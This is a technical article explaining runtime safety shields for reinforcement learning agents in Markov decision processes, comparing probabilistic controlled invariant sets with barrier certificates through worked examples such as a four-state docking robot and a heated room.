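# Runtime safety shields for Markov decision processes: probabilistic controlled invariant sets and barrier certificates compared

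## What a shield does in a Markov decision process

A runtime shield is software that checks each action a controller proposes and replaces those that would make an accident too likely. The controller, or agent, is usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. This procedure does not rule out dangerous actions, and during training the agent has to try actions whose consequences it does not yet know. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) add in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that penalties for accidents do not solve the problem, because even a trained agent that makes the best decisions it can is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe ones.

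Shields come from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines. Earlier work had proposed attaching a small enforcing component to a finished system, and Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) adapted this idea to learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. The shield needs only a model of how things can go wrong, and its guarantee holds for any agent, even a neural network that nobody can verify.

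### States, policies and failure probability

The model is normally a Markov decision process (MDP), which describes a system that moves in discrete steps and partly at random. It has a set of states, each with a set of available actions. When the agent chooses action u in state s, the system moves to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, u), which doesn't depend on earlier states or actions. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone on a grid that tries to fly north from a cell near a building. With probability p it moves north, and with probability 1 − p the wind carries it into the building. An MDP for reinforcement learning also attaches rewards to the moves, but a safety calculation can leave them out.

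The designer marks some states as unsafe, such as a collision or an overflowing tank. For a rule that involves time, such as "once the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds", the designer adds a counter to the state and marks the combinations that break the rule. An accident still counts whatever happens afterwards, so the model can treat unsafe states as absorbing, which means that the system never leaves them.

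A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may depend on the whole history and may be randomised. A Markov policy depends only on the current state and the step number, and a stationary policy depends only on the state. Gao, Johansson and Xie (2019) note in *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets* that randomising never raises the largest achievable probability of remaining in a given set, so a search for the safest policy need only cover deterministic Markov policies. The agent behind a shield need not follow such a policy, and many learned agents randomise.

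For a given policy and starting state, the failure probability is the probability that the system reaches an unsafe state within N steps, where N is called the horizon. A state's least failure probability is the smallest failure probability that any policy can achieve from that state.

The choice of horizon strongly affects the probability of failure. A system with an independent 0.001 risk of failing at each step fails within 1,000 steps with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, about 0.63, and over an infinite horizon with probability 1. Könighofer and colleagues therefore often use a finite horizon, and suggest the mission time, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure requires. An infinite horizon is still informative when the system can reach a state where the danger is over, such as when the drone has landed.

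### Where the shield sits in the loop

Without a shield, the agent observes the state and chooses an action at each step, and the environment, meaning everything outside the agent, then moves to a new state and returns a reward. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put a shield in this loop.

In preemptive shielding, or pre-shielding, the shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before the agent chooses one. The agent in effect learns in a smaller MDP that lacks the other actions. Könighofer and colleagues point out that several common learning algorithms, including proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning, have "masked" versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, which makes pre-shielding simple to set up. It can be difficult with algorithms that have no such version.

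In post-posed shielding, or post-shielding, the agent chooses an action freely, and the shield either passes it on to the environment or executes a backup action instead. This works even for an agent that has finished learning and follows a fixed policy, and the agent needs no information about the shield. If the shield replaces an action while the agent is still learning, the resulting reward belongs to an action the agent did not propose. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either penalizing the proposed action or assigning it the backup action's reward. Under both methods, the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training. Könighofer and colleagues advise assigning the reward to the executed action. They also warn that frequent overwriting can slow exploration. As a partial remedy, the agent can submit a ranking of actions, from which the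 shield takes the highest one it allows.

Pre-shields and post-shields are nearly interchangeable for questions of safety. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, convert a post-shield into a pre-shield by listing the choices that the post-shield would leave unchanged. Converting a pre-shield into a post-shield also requires a rule for picking the backup action. Both kinds of shield still require a way to decide which actions to allow.

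### The classical shield

The original requirement, from Alshiekh and colleagues, is that the system never reach an unsafe state, whatever the agent proposes and however the environment behaves. Blocking only the actions that lead directly to an unsafe state does not guarantee this, because from some states that still look safe, no choice of actions is certain to avoid an unsafe state later.

Their example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. After each switch, the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds. Their shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow at the highest rate add 6 litres, so if nothing flows out, a tank at 94 litres reaches its limit before the valve may close again.

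To find such limits mechanically, Alshiekh and colleagues set the probabilities aside and turn the model into a game, in which the environment is an opponent free to pick any outcome that is possible at all. Könighofer and colleagues describe the calculation, which works backwards from the accidents:

1. Call every unsafe state dangerous.
2. Add each state in which every available action has at least one possible outcome in the dangerous set.
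3. Repeat the second step until it adds nothing new.

The remaining states form the winning region. Each has at least one action whose possible outcomes all lie in the region, so an agent that starts there never has to leave. The classical shield allows all such actions and no others. Computing the region takes time proportional to the size of the game graph.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of this shield. The first, correctness, is that no run the shield permits breaks the safety rule, provided that the model covers everything the real environment can do. The second, which they call minimum interference, is that the shield blocks actions only when necessary. They argue that for every blocked action there is some MDP, consistent with the model and with all observations so far, in which taking the action leaves a positive probability of a later violation, no matter how the agent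 acts from then on. The shield blocks the action even if that probability is one in a billion.

Control theorists define the same object using robust controlled invariant sets. In the notation of Gao and colleagues, a set of states Q is robust controlled invariant if for every state x in Q there is an action u with T(Q | x, u) = 1, where T(Q | x, u) is the probability that the next state lies in Q. The condition covers only one step, but because the next state is also in Q, a suitable action is available again, and the guarantee extends to an infinite horizon. The union of two such sets is also such a set, and *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (2023) uses this fact to show that there is a single largest one, which contains all the others. In a finite MDP, the largest robust controlled invariant set among the safe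 states is the winning region.

### When certainty is out of reach

The largest set may be empty. *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) examines how this depends on a system's dynamics and the size of its disturbances. It considers the set of states that a controller can keep within the constraints for at least k steps against any disturbance. This set can only shrink as k grows, and if it is empty for some k, the constraints contain no robust controlled invariant set.

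Randomness alone often produces this outcome. Gao and colleagues model the temperature of a room in which people, sunlight and electrical devices add a normally distributed disturbance at each one-minute step. Because such a disturbance can be arbitrarily large, no bounded range of temperatures is a robust controlled invariant set, and a classical shield would allow no heating action. Yet Gao and colleagues compute a policy that keeps the room between 23 °C and 28 °C for 50 minutes with probability of at least 0.98 from every starting temperature in that range, which is presumably enough in practice.

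Even where safety can be guaranteed, a shield may have to block nearly all of the agent's chosen actions to guarantee it. Heck and colleagues ran classical shields on several small benchmarks, in each of which some policy avoids accidents altogether. One is a corridor of 5 by 3 cells with a slippery floor and a pit. Without a shield, an agent trained purely for reward falls into the pit with probability 0.125. The classical shield reduces this probability to zero but allows only 2 per cent of the agent's actions. It also allows only 2 per cent for a second agent, trained to prefer safe choices. The share allowed varies widely by task. For reward-driven agents it was 21 and 16 per cent in two drone-delivery grids, but 77 per cent in a power-management problem, where most of the agent's chosen actions carried no risk.

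Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, had already concluded that, in practice, a shield should permit violations with a small probability. This requires a tolerance ε, the largest failure probability the designer will accept. The classical shield is the case ε = 0. Gao and colleagues instead use ε for the probability of staying safe, so their ε = 0.98 corresponds to a tolerance of 0.02.

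A small tolerance can make a large difference to behaviour. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates this with a drone that delivers packages on a grid where wind displaces it with probability 0.05 in each cell. The shields cover a horizon of 20 steps. With ε = 0, the drone had to fly around a building and earned a lower final reward. With ε = 0.03 or 0.05, it could fly between the buildings, keeping slightly farther from the walls than an unshielded drone did, and it learned faster than both the unshielded drone and the one with no tolerance. The advantage in learning speed may not carry over beyond this single toy environment. The detour under ε = 0 is less specific to this example, because a shield with no tolerance rules out every route on which the wind could cause a crash within the horizon.

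A classical shield requires only the set of possible outcomes, whereas a shield that tolerates some risk (ε > 0) also requires their probabilities. Könighofer and colleagues cite a lack of data for estimating these probabilities as one reason to keep the worst-case view. A wrong model undermines both kinds of shield. For example, if the model omits a transition that leads to a crash, the shield will let the agent take it.

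### A four-state example

A small MDP shows the difficulty in numbers. A robot has to reach its dock, D, where it is safe. It starts in state a, where it can drive carefully or fast. Careful driving sometimes leaves it in an awkward state, b, with only one way out. State X is a crash. Both D and X are absorbing.

| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| a | careful | D with probability 0.9, b with probability 0.1 |
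| a | fast | D with probability 0.95, X with probability 0.05 |
| b | the only action | a with probability 0.8, X with probability 0.2 |

The classical calculation starts by marking X as dangerous. It then adds b, because the only action in b can lead to X, and then a, because careful driving can lead to b and fast driving can lead to X. Only the dock remains in the winning region. A classical shield therefore has no action to allow in a, although the robot gets home safely from there most of the time. According to Könighofer and colleagues, computing a shield is formally impossible in such a case, and the practical solution is to lower the safety requirement.

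How far to lower it depends on the least failure probabilities. Write f(a) and f(b) for their values over an infinite horizon; clearly f(D) = 0 and f(X) = 1. From a, the robot takes the better of its two actions. Careful driving fails only by way of b, and fast driving fails with probability 0.05 at once. From b there is nothing to choose. This gives two equations:

f(a) = min{0.1 · f(b), 0.05}

f(b) = 0.2 + 0.8 · f(a)

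Suppose careful driving is the better action. Then f(a) = 0.1 · (0.2 + 0.8 · f(a)) = 0.02 + 0.08 · f(a), so 0.92 · f(a) = 0.02 and f(a) = 1/46, about 0.0217. The second equation then gives f(b) = 5/23, about 0.2174. Since 0.0217 is less than 0.05, careful driving is the better action, as supposed.

A robot that always drives carefully thus crashes in about one run out of 46 from a, while one that always drives fast crashes in one run out of 20. Policies that mix the two fall in between. For example, a robot that drives carefully at first and fast after any return from b crashes with probability 0.1 · (0.2 + 0.8 · 0.05) = 0.024. No policy meets a tolerance of ε = 0.01 from a. With ε = 0.03, the careful policy meets the tolerance but the fast one does not. From b, every policy crashes with probability at least 0.2174, so none meets a tolerance of 0.03 there, even though the careful policy that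 meets it from a passes through b in some runs.

The failure probability also depends on the horizon. Over one step, careful driving from a cannot fail, because the robot gets no further than b, so a shield with a one-step horizon would rate it as risk-free. Over two steps, it fails with probability 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.02. The remaining 0.0017 comes from runs that return to a and get stuck again.

One can solve for the minimum failure probabilities by hand in a four-state system, but larger systems need a general method. One of the two main methods computes a probabilistic controlled invariant set, a set of states from which some policy can keep the system inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. The other searches for a barrier certificate, a non-negative function of the state that is at least 1 on unsafe states and whose expected value grows by at most a fixed amount per step.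 Its value at the initial state can be used to calculate an upper bound on the failure probability.

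## Computing a probabilistic controlled invariant set

In a robust controlled invariant set, some action is certain to keep the state inside the set at every step. Gao and colleagues instead require the whole run to stay inside with at least a given probability. They call a set of states Q an N-step probabilistic controlled invariant set (PCIS) if, for every state x in Q, some Markov policy keeps a run from x in Q at all times 0, 1, …, N with probability at least 1 − ε. For an infinite-horizon PCIS, some stationary policy must keep the run in Q forever with at least that probability.

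Some earlier definitions of probabilistic invariance require only that the state be in the set with a given probability at each time step. This is much weaker than requiring the state to stay in the set for the whole run with that probability, because a small risk at each step can add up to a large one.

If Q contains no unsafe states, some policy keeps the failure probability at or below ε from every state in Q. The actual probability is often lower, because a run can leave Q without reaching an unsafe state.

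A designer normally starts from a region of safe states and wants the largest PCIS inside it. The method's inner calculation finds the highest probability of staying in a fixed set, and its outer loop shrinks the set.

### The best chance of staying in a fixed set

The inner calculation is a value recursion. Let V_k(x) be the highest probability, over all policies, of staying in Q from time k to time N when the state at time k is x. At the horizon nothing more can go wrong, and each earlier value follows from the next one:

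V_N(x) = 1 for every x in Q

V_k(x) = max over u of Σ T(y | x, u) · V_{k+1}(y), summed over the states y in Q

The sum covers only states in Q, so a run that leaves Q contributes nothing, even if it later returns. V_0(x) is the highest probability of staying in Q for all N steps when starting from x. Choosing an action that attains the maximum at each state and step gives an optimal policy.

Abate, Prandini and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, prove that this recursion is correct for systems that combine discrete modes with continuous quantities, such as a set of heaters and the temperatures of the rooms they warm. For each run, they multiply N + 1 factors, one per time, each equal to 1 if the state is in the safe set and 0 otherwise. The product is 1 if the run never leaves the safe set and 0 otherwise,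 so its expected value is the probability of staying. Dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step, then maximises this probability. They also derive a recursion that minimises the probability of leaving, and the two values add up to 1 at every state and step. An optimal policy always exists when there are finitely many actions. If the actions form a continuous range, policies might approach the best value without any reaching it, and they give a compactness condition that rules this out.

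For the four-state robot, take Q = {D, a, b}, which is everything except the crash. The recursion gives these values:

| Steps remaining | D | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.784 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.9784 | 0.784 |
| no limit | 1 | 45/46 ≈ 0.9783 | 18/23 ≈ 0.7826 |

For example, the entry for a with two steps remaining is the larger of 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 0.8 = 0.98 for careful driving and 0.95 for fast driving. The last row agrees with the least failure probabilities of 1/46 and 5/23 found earlier.

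For an infinite horizon, Gao and colleagues apply the same update repeatedly. The values never rise, because each further step is another chance to leave, so they converge. Under a compactness condition like the one above, the limit is the best probability of staying forever, and some stationary policy attains it. Stopping the iteration early overstates safety. For example, a tolerance of 0.021 requires a probability of at least 0.979. The value at a after two updates is 0.98, which meets this requirement, but the true value is 0.9783, which does not.

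### Shrinking the set

A PCIS needs a high staying probability from every one of its states. The outer loop removes the states that fall short:

1. Let P be the whole region Q.
2. Compute the best probability of staying in P from each state of P.
3. Remove every state whose probability is below 1 − ε.
4. If any states were below the threshold, go back to step 2 with the smaller set. Otherwise stop.

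The second step has to be repeated because removing states may lower the probability of staying in the set from the states that remain. Any path a policy takes through a removed state now counts as leaving the set.

When the loop stops, every remaining state meets the threshold, so the result is a PCIS (or the empty set). It is also the largest PCIS in Q, because the loop never removes a state of any PCIS R in Q. At the start, P contains R. If P contains R at the beginning of a round, then from each state of R some policy stays in R, and therefore in P, with probability at least 1 − ε, so step 3 removes no state of R. In a finite state space, each round except the last removes at least one state, so the loop must end. In a continuous space, Gao and colleagues prove only that the sets converge to a limit.

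In the robot example with an infinite horizon and ε = 0.06, the threshold is 0.94. The first round starts with {D, a, b} and removes b, whose staying probability of 0.7826 is below the threshold. In the second round, careful driving from a leaves {D, a} by reaching b with probability 0.1, while fast driving leaves the set with probability 0.05. The best staying probability from a is now 0.95, which is still above the threshold, so the loop stops with {D, a}.

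With ε = 0.04, the threshold is 0.96. The first round again removes b. In the second round, the value at a is 0.95, so the loop removes a as well, leaving only {D}. Yet the least failure probability from a is 0.0217, well within the tolerance. The loop removes a because the only policy safe enough passes through b, which isn't safe enough to belong to the set.

In the example with ε = 0.06, the policy that best keeps the robot in {D, a} is fast driving, which crashes in 5 per cent of runs. Careful driving crashes in about 2 per cent but leaves the set more often. The recursion counts every exit as a failure, so it selects fast driving despite the higher crash rate. Both policies satisfy the tolerance, but a designer who used the PCIS policy as the robot's controller would more than double the crash rate compared with careful driving.

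### Unions and intersections

If one PCIS has horizon N₁ and tolerance ε₁, and another has N₂ and ε₂, their union is a PCIS with the shorter horizon and the larger tolerance. A run that starts in either set can follow that set's policy, and it is at least as likely to stay in the union as in that set. As with robust sets, the largest PCIS for a given horizon and tolerance in a finite state space is therefore the union of all PCISs with that horizon and tolerance.

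The intersection of two probabilistic controlled invariant sets may not be one itself, because the two sets may rely on different policies. Suppose a vehicle at a junction can turn left into one parking bay or right into another, and stays in whichever bay it enters. The junction and the left bay form a set that the vehicle can stay in with certainty, and so do the junction and the right bay. The two sets share only the junction, which the vehicle leaves whichever way it turns.

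Even when one policy works for both sets, their intersection may need a larger tolerance. Some runs might leave the first set and other runs the second, so the probability of leaving the intersection can reach, but not exceed, ε₁ + ε₂.

### The maximal probabilistic safe set

Abate and colleagues compute a different set with the same recursion. Their maximal probabilistic safe set contains every state from which some policy avoids the unsafe states for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. The procedure above produces this set after its first round of removals. A run may leave this set as long as it doesn't reach an unsafe state, whereas a run that leaves a PCIS has failed.

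Every PCIS of safe states is therefore part of the maximal probabilistic safe set for the same horizon and tolerance. For the four-state robot, the two differ over a range of tolerances:

| Tolerance ε, infinite horizon | Maximal probabilistic safe set | Largest PCIS |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.0217 | {D} | {D} |
| from 0.0217 to just below 0.05 | {D, a} | {D} |
| from 0.05 to just below 0.2174 | {D, a} | {D, a} |
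| 0.2174 or more | {D, a, b} | {D, a, b} |

The maximal probabilistic safe set and the largest PCIS can differ even over a single step with no tolerance (N = 1, ε = 0). Driving carefully from a cannot lead to a crash in one step, so a belongs to the maximal probabilistic safe set. The largest PCIS is still {D}, because every action in a may lead outside {D, a}.

The larger set contains the states where the system may start. With ε = 0.04, the robot may start in a if it then drives carefully, but in one run out of ten it moves to b, where no policy meets the tolerance any longer. With a PCIS, a policy that meets the tolerance is available from the current state as long as the system has not left the set. Gao and colleagues present this as the main difference between their sets and those of Abate and colleagues. In the robot example, the PCIS excludes the useful starting state a.

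The number of states a tolerance adds depends on the system. Omidi, Petrik and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs*, computed infinite-horizon maximal probabilistic safe sets for two standard control problems. These were an inverted pendulum that has to stay nearly upright and a double integrator, which is a mass on a line that has to keep its position and speed within limits. As they lowered the required staying probability from 1 towards 0.4, the pendulum's set almost doubled in size, while the double integrator's hardly grew. The sizes are approximate because they estimated each transition probability from 100 simulated disturbances and moved each outcome to the nearest grid point.

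### Linear and mixed-integer programmes

For a finite state space and a finite horizon, Gao and colleagues carry out the inner calculation with a linear programme, which minimises or maximises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. It has one variable v_k(x) for each state x in P and each time k:

minimise Σ v_k(x) over all k and x

subject to v_k(x) ≥ Σ T(y | x, u) · v_{k+1}(y) for every x in P, every action u and every k < N, with the sum over y in P

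and v_N(x) ≥ 1 for every x in P

The inequalities require v_k(x) to be at least the value of each available action, and the minimisation makes it equal to the largest of these values. For the robot with N = 2, careful driving requires v_0(a) ≥ 0.98 and fast driving requires v_0(a) ≥ 0.95, so the programme returns 0.98. An action is optimal if its inequality holds with equality, as it does here for careful driving. The programme gives the same numbers as the recursion. *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming* (2022) likewise computes finite-horizon safety probabilities by both dynamic and linear programming. Both methods need the transition probabilities as input, though *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) replaces the exact values with lower bounds estimated from data.

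With an infinite horizon there is no last step to start from. The best staying probability g(x) has to satisfy an equation in which it appears on both sides:

g(x) = max over u of Σ T(y | x, u) · g(y), summed over y in P

This equation has more than one solution, including g(x) = 0 for every state x. In the robot example with P = {D, a, b}, the equation at D is g(D) = g(D), so g(D) can be any number c between 0 and 1. The other two equations then give g(a) = 45c/46 and g(b) = 18c/23, and the solution equals the true probabilities only when c = 1.

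A linear programme modelled on the finite-horizon one gives the wrong solution. If it minimises the sum of the g(x) subject to g(x) ≥ Σ T(y | x, u) · g(y), the result is zero everywhere. If it maximises the sum under the same inequalities and g(x) ≤ 1, the result is 1 everywhere, as if no state carried any risk. Both versions fail because the inequalities do not require g(x) to equal the value of any action.

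Gao and colleagues add that requirement with binary variables. Their mixed-integer linear programme has a variable κ(x, u), equal to 0 or 1, for each state and action:

maximise Σ g(x) over all x in P

subject to, for every x in P and every action u:

g(x) ≥ Σ T(y | x, u) · g(y)

g(x) ≤ Σ T(y | x, u) · g(y) + (1 − κ(x, u)) · Δ

Σ κ(x, u) ≥ 1, summed over u

0 ≤ g(x) ≤ 1

Here Δ is any constant greater than 1. Where κ(x, u) = 0, the second inequality has no effect, because g(x) cannot exceed 1. Where κ(x, u) = 1, the two inequalities force g(x) to equal the value of action u. Each state needs at least one such action, so g must solve the original equation. The maximisation selects the greatest solution, which Gao and colleagues show is the true staying probability. In state x, they use an action with κ(x, u) = 1 in the result. For the robot, the programme returns the correct values of 1, 45/46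 and 18/23.

Mixed-integer programmes are much harder to solve than linear ones in general, but the binary variables are avoidable. Omidi and colleagues obtain the same probabilities from a linear programme with a second set of real variables. They give the system a reward of 1 in each step that it spends in a safe state and make the unsafe states absorbing, with reward 0. A run that never fails has a long-run average reward of 1, while a run that fails at any point has an average of 0. The best expected average reward is therefore the best probability of staying safe forever. The standard linear programme for average reward minimises a weighted sum of the g(x), subject to the inequalities above and to

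g(x) + h(x) ≥ 1 + Σ T(y | x, u) · h(y) for every safe state x and every action u

where h(x) is an auxiliary variable that accounts for the differences between states before the long-run average settles. At the robot's dock, h(D) appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves g(D) ≥ 1. This excludes the zero solution. The minimisation then gives 45/46 at a and 18/23 at b. Omidi and colleagues use the programme once, on a whole safe region, but it would serve equally well within each round of the outer loop, with the states already removed treated as unsafe.

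Probabilistic model checking, the branch of formal verification that computes such probabilities, deals with the problem by first examining the graph of possible transitions. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021), its tools identify the states where the probability is exactly 0 or 1 and use linear programming or iterative methods to find the optimal values. Once D is fixed at 1 in the robot example, the ordinary minimisation gives the right answer. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) describes a method that tightens lower and upper bounds on the answer until they nearly meet. It also has to preprocess the model, because otherwise the bounds may converge to different solutions of the same equation. The mixed-integer programme is therefore one of several exact methods, and probably not the one to choose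 for a large model.

### Continuous state spaces

When states and actions are continuous, such as a temperature and a heating power, Gao and colleagues replace the system with a finite one. They divide the region Q into cells no wider than δ and choose one representative state in each. They do the same with the actions. They compute the finite model's transition probabilities from the probability density of the next state, evaluated at the representatives. If these probabilities add up to more than 1, they scale them down.

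The staying probabilities of the finite model are only approximations. To bound the error, Gao and colleagues assume that Q is compact and that the density of the next state changes by at most L times the change in the current state and action. Let φ(Q) be the length, area or volume of Q, depending on its dimension. The staying probability V_0 of the real system and that of the finite model then differ by at most τ₀δ, where τ₀ comes from a recursion of its own:

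τ_N = 0

τ_k = τ_{k+1} + 4 · φ(Q) · L

Over N steps this adds up to τ₀ = 4N · φ(Q) · L. Of the four units of φ(Q)Lδ at each step, one comes from using the nearest available grid action, two from replacing the density with one that is constant within each cell, and one from treating all states in a cell like its representative.

A set of cells that is a PCIS of the finite model with tolerance ε′ is therefore a PCIS of the real system with tolerance ε′ + τ₀δ. To guarantee a tolerance of ε, Gao and colleagues choose δ smaller than ε/τ₀ and run the outer loop on the finite model with the stricter tolerance ε − τ₀δ. Gao and colleagues recompute the correction τ₀δ in each round, because φ and hence τ₀ shrink as the set shrinks. The result is a PCIS, but it may be smaller than the largest one, because the stricter tolerance can remove states that qualify under ε. The method cannot guarantee a tolerance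 of ε = 0, however fine the grid.

The bound also grows in proportion to N, so it becomes useless for an infinite horizon. A sharper analysis would not solve this in general. *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* (2012) treats a grid approximation as a small change to the transition probabilities and shows that a bound on the error in one step does not bound the error over an infinite horizon. In the robot example, suppose an approximation gives the dock a one-in-a-million chance per step of leading to a crash. The dock's staying probability then falls by about 0.00005 over 50 steps, but over an infinite horizon it falls from 1 to 0, and the values at a and b fall to 0 with it.

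### Why staying forever requires a robust set

The existence theorem of Gao and colleagues gives a necessary condition and a sufficient condition for a nonempty set Q to be an infinite-horizon PCIS with ε < 1. It is based on the idea that a system that takes even a small fixed risk of leaving Q at every step will eventually leave.

The necessary condition is that Q contains a robust controlled invariant set R, and that from every state of Q outside R, some action keeps the next state in Q with probability at least 1 − ε. The proof starts with the states of Q where the staying probability g is highest. At each of these states, g is an average of its values at the possible next states, with 0 for those outside Q. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does, so the best action must lead with certainty to a state where g is also highest. The states with the highest g therefore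 form a robust controlled invariant set, and the staying probability from each of them is 1.

This argument assumes that some state has the highest value, which is true of any finite set but not of every infinite one. Consider a machine that fails with probability 1/2 in its first step, 1/4 in its second, 1/8 in its third and so on. It survives forever with probability about 0.29. If its state is the number of steps completed, then no set of working states is robust, since every step carries some risk. The staying probability approaches 1 as the machine ages but never reaches it. The theorem therefore needs an extra condition on Q, which Gao and colleagues leave implicit.

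Related results for systems without a control input assume a compact safe set. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, consider systems with continuous dynamics whose disturbances can fall anywhere in a known bounded range. They prove that a compact safe set contains a robust invariant set if and only if the system has a positive probability of staying safe forever from at least one state. The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) states a similar theorem using absorbing sets, which a system without control inputs never leaves once inside. If a compact safe set contains no absorbing set, the probability of staying in the safe set forever is zero from every state.

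The sufficient condition in the theorem of Gao and colleagues is that Q contains a robust controlled invariant set R such that, for every state x of Q outside R, some action u satisfies

T(R | x, u) + (1 − ε) · T(Q \ R | x, u) ≥ 1 − ε

where Q \ R is the part of Q outside R. The first term covers moves into R, from which the system can stay forever. The second covers moves to other states of Q, from which it can stay with probability at least 1 − ε. The reasoning may look circular, since it uses the staying probability it is meant to establish, but an induction on the number of steps makes it sound. Over zero steps every state of Q has staying probability 1. If every state has at least 1 − ε over k steps, the inequality gives at least 1 − ε over k + 1.

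This suggests a construction with two steps, which Gao and colleagues propose for continuous systems:

1. Compute a robust controlled invariant set R within Q.
2. Collect all states of Q from which some action reaches R in a single step with probability at least 1 − ε.

The collected states, which include R, form an infinite-horizon PCIS. The construction needs no outer loop and has no error that grows with the horizon. However, it may miss part of the largest PCIS because it leaves out states that need more than one step to reach R. For the robot, R is {D}. With ε = 0.06, fast driving reaches D from a with probability 0.95, so the construction finds {D, a}, which is the largest PCIS. With ε = 0.22, the largest PCIS is {D, a, b}, but the construction still returns {D, a} because b has no direct route to D.

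Finding R is the difficult part for many continuous systems. Gao and colleagues say that computing robust sets is well studied and refer to existing algorithms, but the 2021 survey reports that the literature has no computational method for finding absorbing sets of continuous systems. Wu and colleagues have since used optimisation to compute robust invariant sets for systems without control inputs, using only the dynamics and the range of the disturbances. If the disturbance is unbounded, as in the room-temperature example, a bounded region contains no robust set to start from.

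### The method on three systems

Gao and colleagues try the method on a linear system, a mobile robot and the heated room described earlier. The linear system has one control input and a state of two numbers, which both have to stay between −0.5 and 0.5. Without control, the state spirals outwards. A normally distributed disturbance with standard deviation 1/30 acts on each number at every step. For a horizon of N = 5 and a staying probability of 0.80 (a tolerance of ε = 0.20), the outer loop stops after 8 iterations. They repeat the calculation with horizons of 1 and 3 and with staying probabilities of 0.70 and 0.90. The set shrinks or stays the same as the horizon gets longer or the required probability gets higher.

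The paper ignores the discretisation error in this example on the grounds that L is small, but L must be at least the maximum slope of the disturbance density, e^(−1/2)/(2πσ³), which is about 2,600 for σ = 1/30. The region has area 1, so τ₀ is at least 4 · 5 · 2,600 = 52,000, and the error bound drops below the tolerance only if δ is less than about 0.000004. The paper's density formula omits a factor of 1/σ² = 900, which may be why L appeared small. The computed sets could still be accurate, since the bound describes the worst case, but the calculation does not prove that they meet the stated tolerance.

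For the same system, Gao and colleagues also use the two-step construction to find an infinite-horizon PCIS with ε = 0.20. They first cut the disturbance off at ±0.05 so that a robust set exists. The resulting PCIS is visibly larger than the robust set, which lies at its centre, so accepting some risk adds starting states. But the cut-off is at only 1.5 standard deviations. Without it, at least one of the two disturbances would exceed the limit in about a quarter of steps, and no infinite-horizon PCIS with ε < 1 would exist in this region. The infinite-horizon guarantee therefore applies to a considerably milder disturbance than the five-step guarantee does.

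The mobile robot moves on a grid of 4 by 4 cells and can face in four directions, which gives 64 states. It can drive forwards, drive backwards, or turn left or right and then drive. When it drives forwards, it moves as intended with probability 0.80 and drifts left or right with probability 0.10 each. A right turn followed by a move works with probability 0.95; otherwise the robot is equally likely to go straight on or to turn 180 degrees before it moves. Some cells contain obstacles, and one is an absorbing region, which serves as the robust set that the existence theorem requires. With a tolerance of 0.10, the loop with the mixed-integer programme finds the largest infinite-horizon PCIS in 2 iterations. In the one 30-step run that Gao and colleagues simulate, the robot reaches the absorbing region without a collision. A single run is weak evidence about a probability, but the guarantee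 rests on the calculation, which has no grid error because the state space is finite.

In the room, the temperature x follows the equation

x_{k+1} = 0.9 · x_k + u_k + 0.1 · 15 + w_k

where u_k is the heating or cooling, limited to between −2 and 2, 15 °C is the outside temperature, and w_k is a normal disturbance with standard deviation 0.5. Since the staying probability for N = 50 is above 0.98 throughout the range from 23 °C to 28 °C, the whole range is a PCIS with ε = 0.02 and the loop has nothing to remove. Gao and colleagues do not report the grid size, and the error bound would call for cells narrower than about 0.00002 °C.

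They check this result with 1,000 simulated runs that start at the lower limit of 23 °C. The temperature falls below the limit with an average probability of 0.015, against the tolerance of 0.02. If this is the share of runs that fell below 23 °C, it supports the calculated result but would not be enough to establish it alone, because a true probability of 0.02 would produce a share this low about 15 per cent of the time. The guarantee cannot be extended from 50 minutes to an unlimited period, because the range contains no robust controlled invariant set and the temperature will therefore eventually leave it under any heating policy.

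## What a barrier certificate proves

A barrier certificate is a function of the state that is low where the system starts and high on the unsafe states. If the function can't rise along a run, or rises only slowly on average, a run that starts low is unlikely to reach an unsafe state. Checking a certificate requires looking only one step ahead from each state, whereas the value recursion works through the whole horizon.

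### A level that no run can cross

The idea is simplest without probabilities. Prajna (2005), in *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, considers systems that follow a differential equation ẋ = f(x, d), where the disturbance d can take any value in a known set. He looks for a differentiable function B with three properties:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every possible starting state
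- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state
- (∂B/∂x) · f(x, d) ≤ 0 at every state and for every possible disturbance

The last expression is the rate at which B changes along a run. Since it is never positive, a run that starts with B at or below zero can never reach a state where B is above zero. In the same way, the total energy of a marble rolling in a bowl with friction never increases, so a marble that starts with too little energy to reach the rim stays in the bowl. We can conclude this without calculating the marble's path. Control theorists prove stability similarly, using Lyapunov functions.

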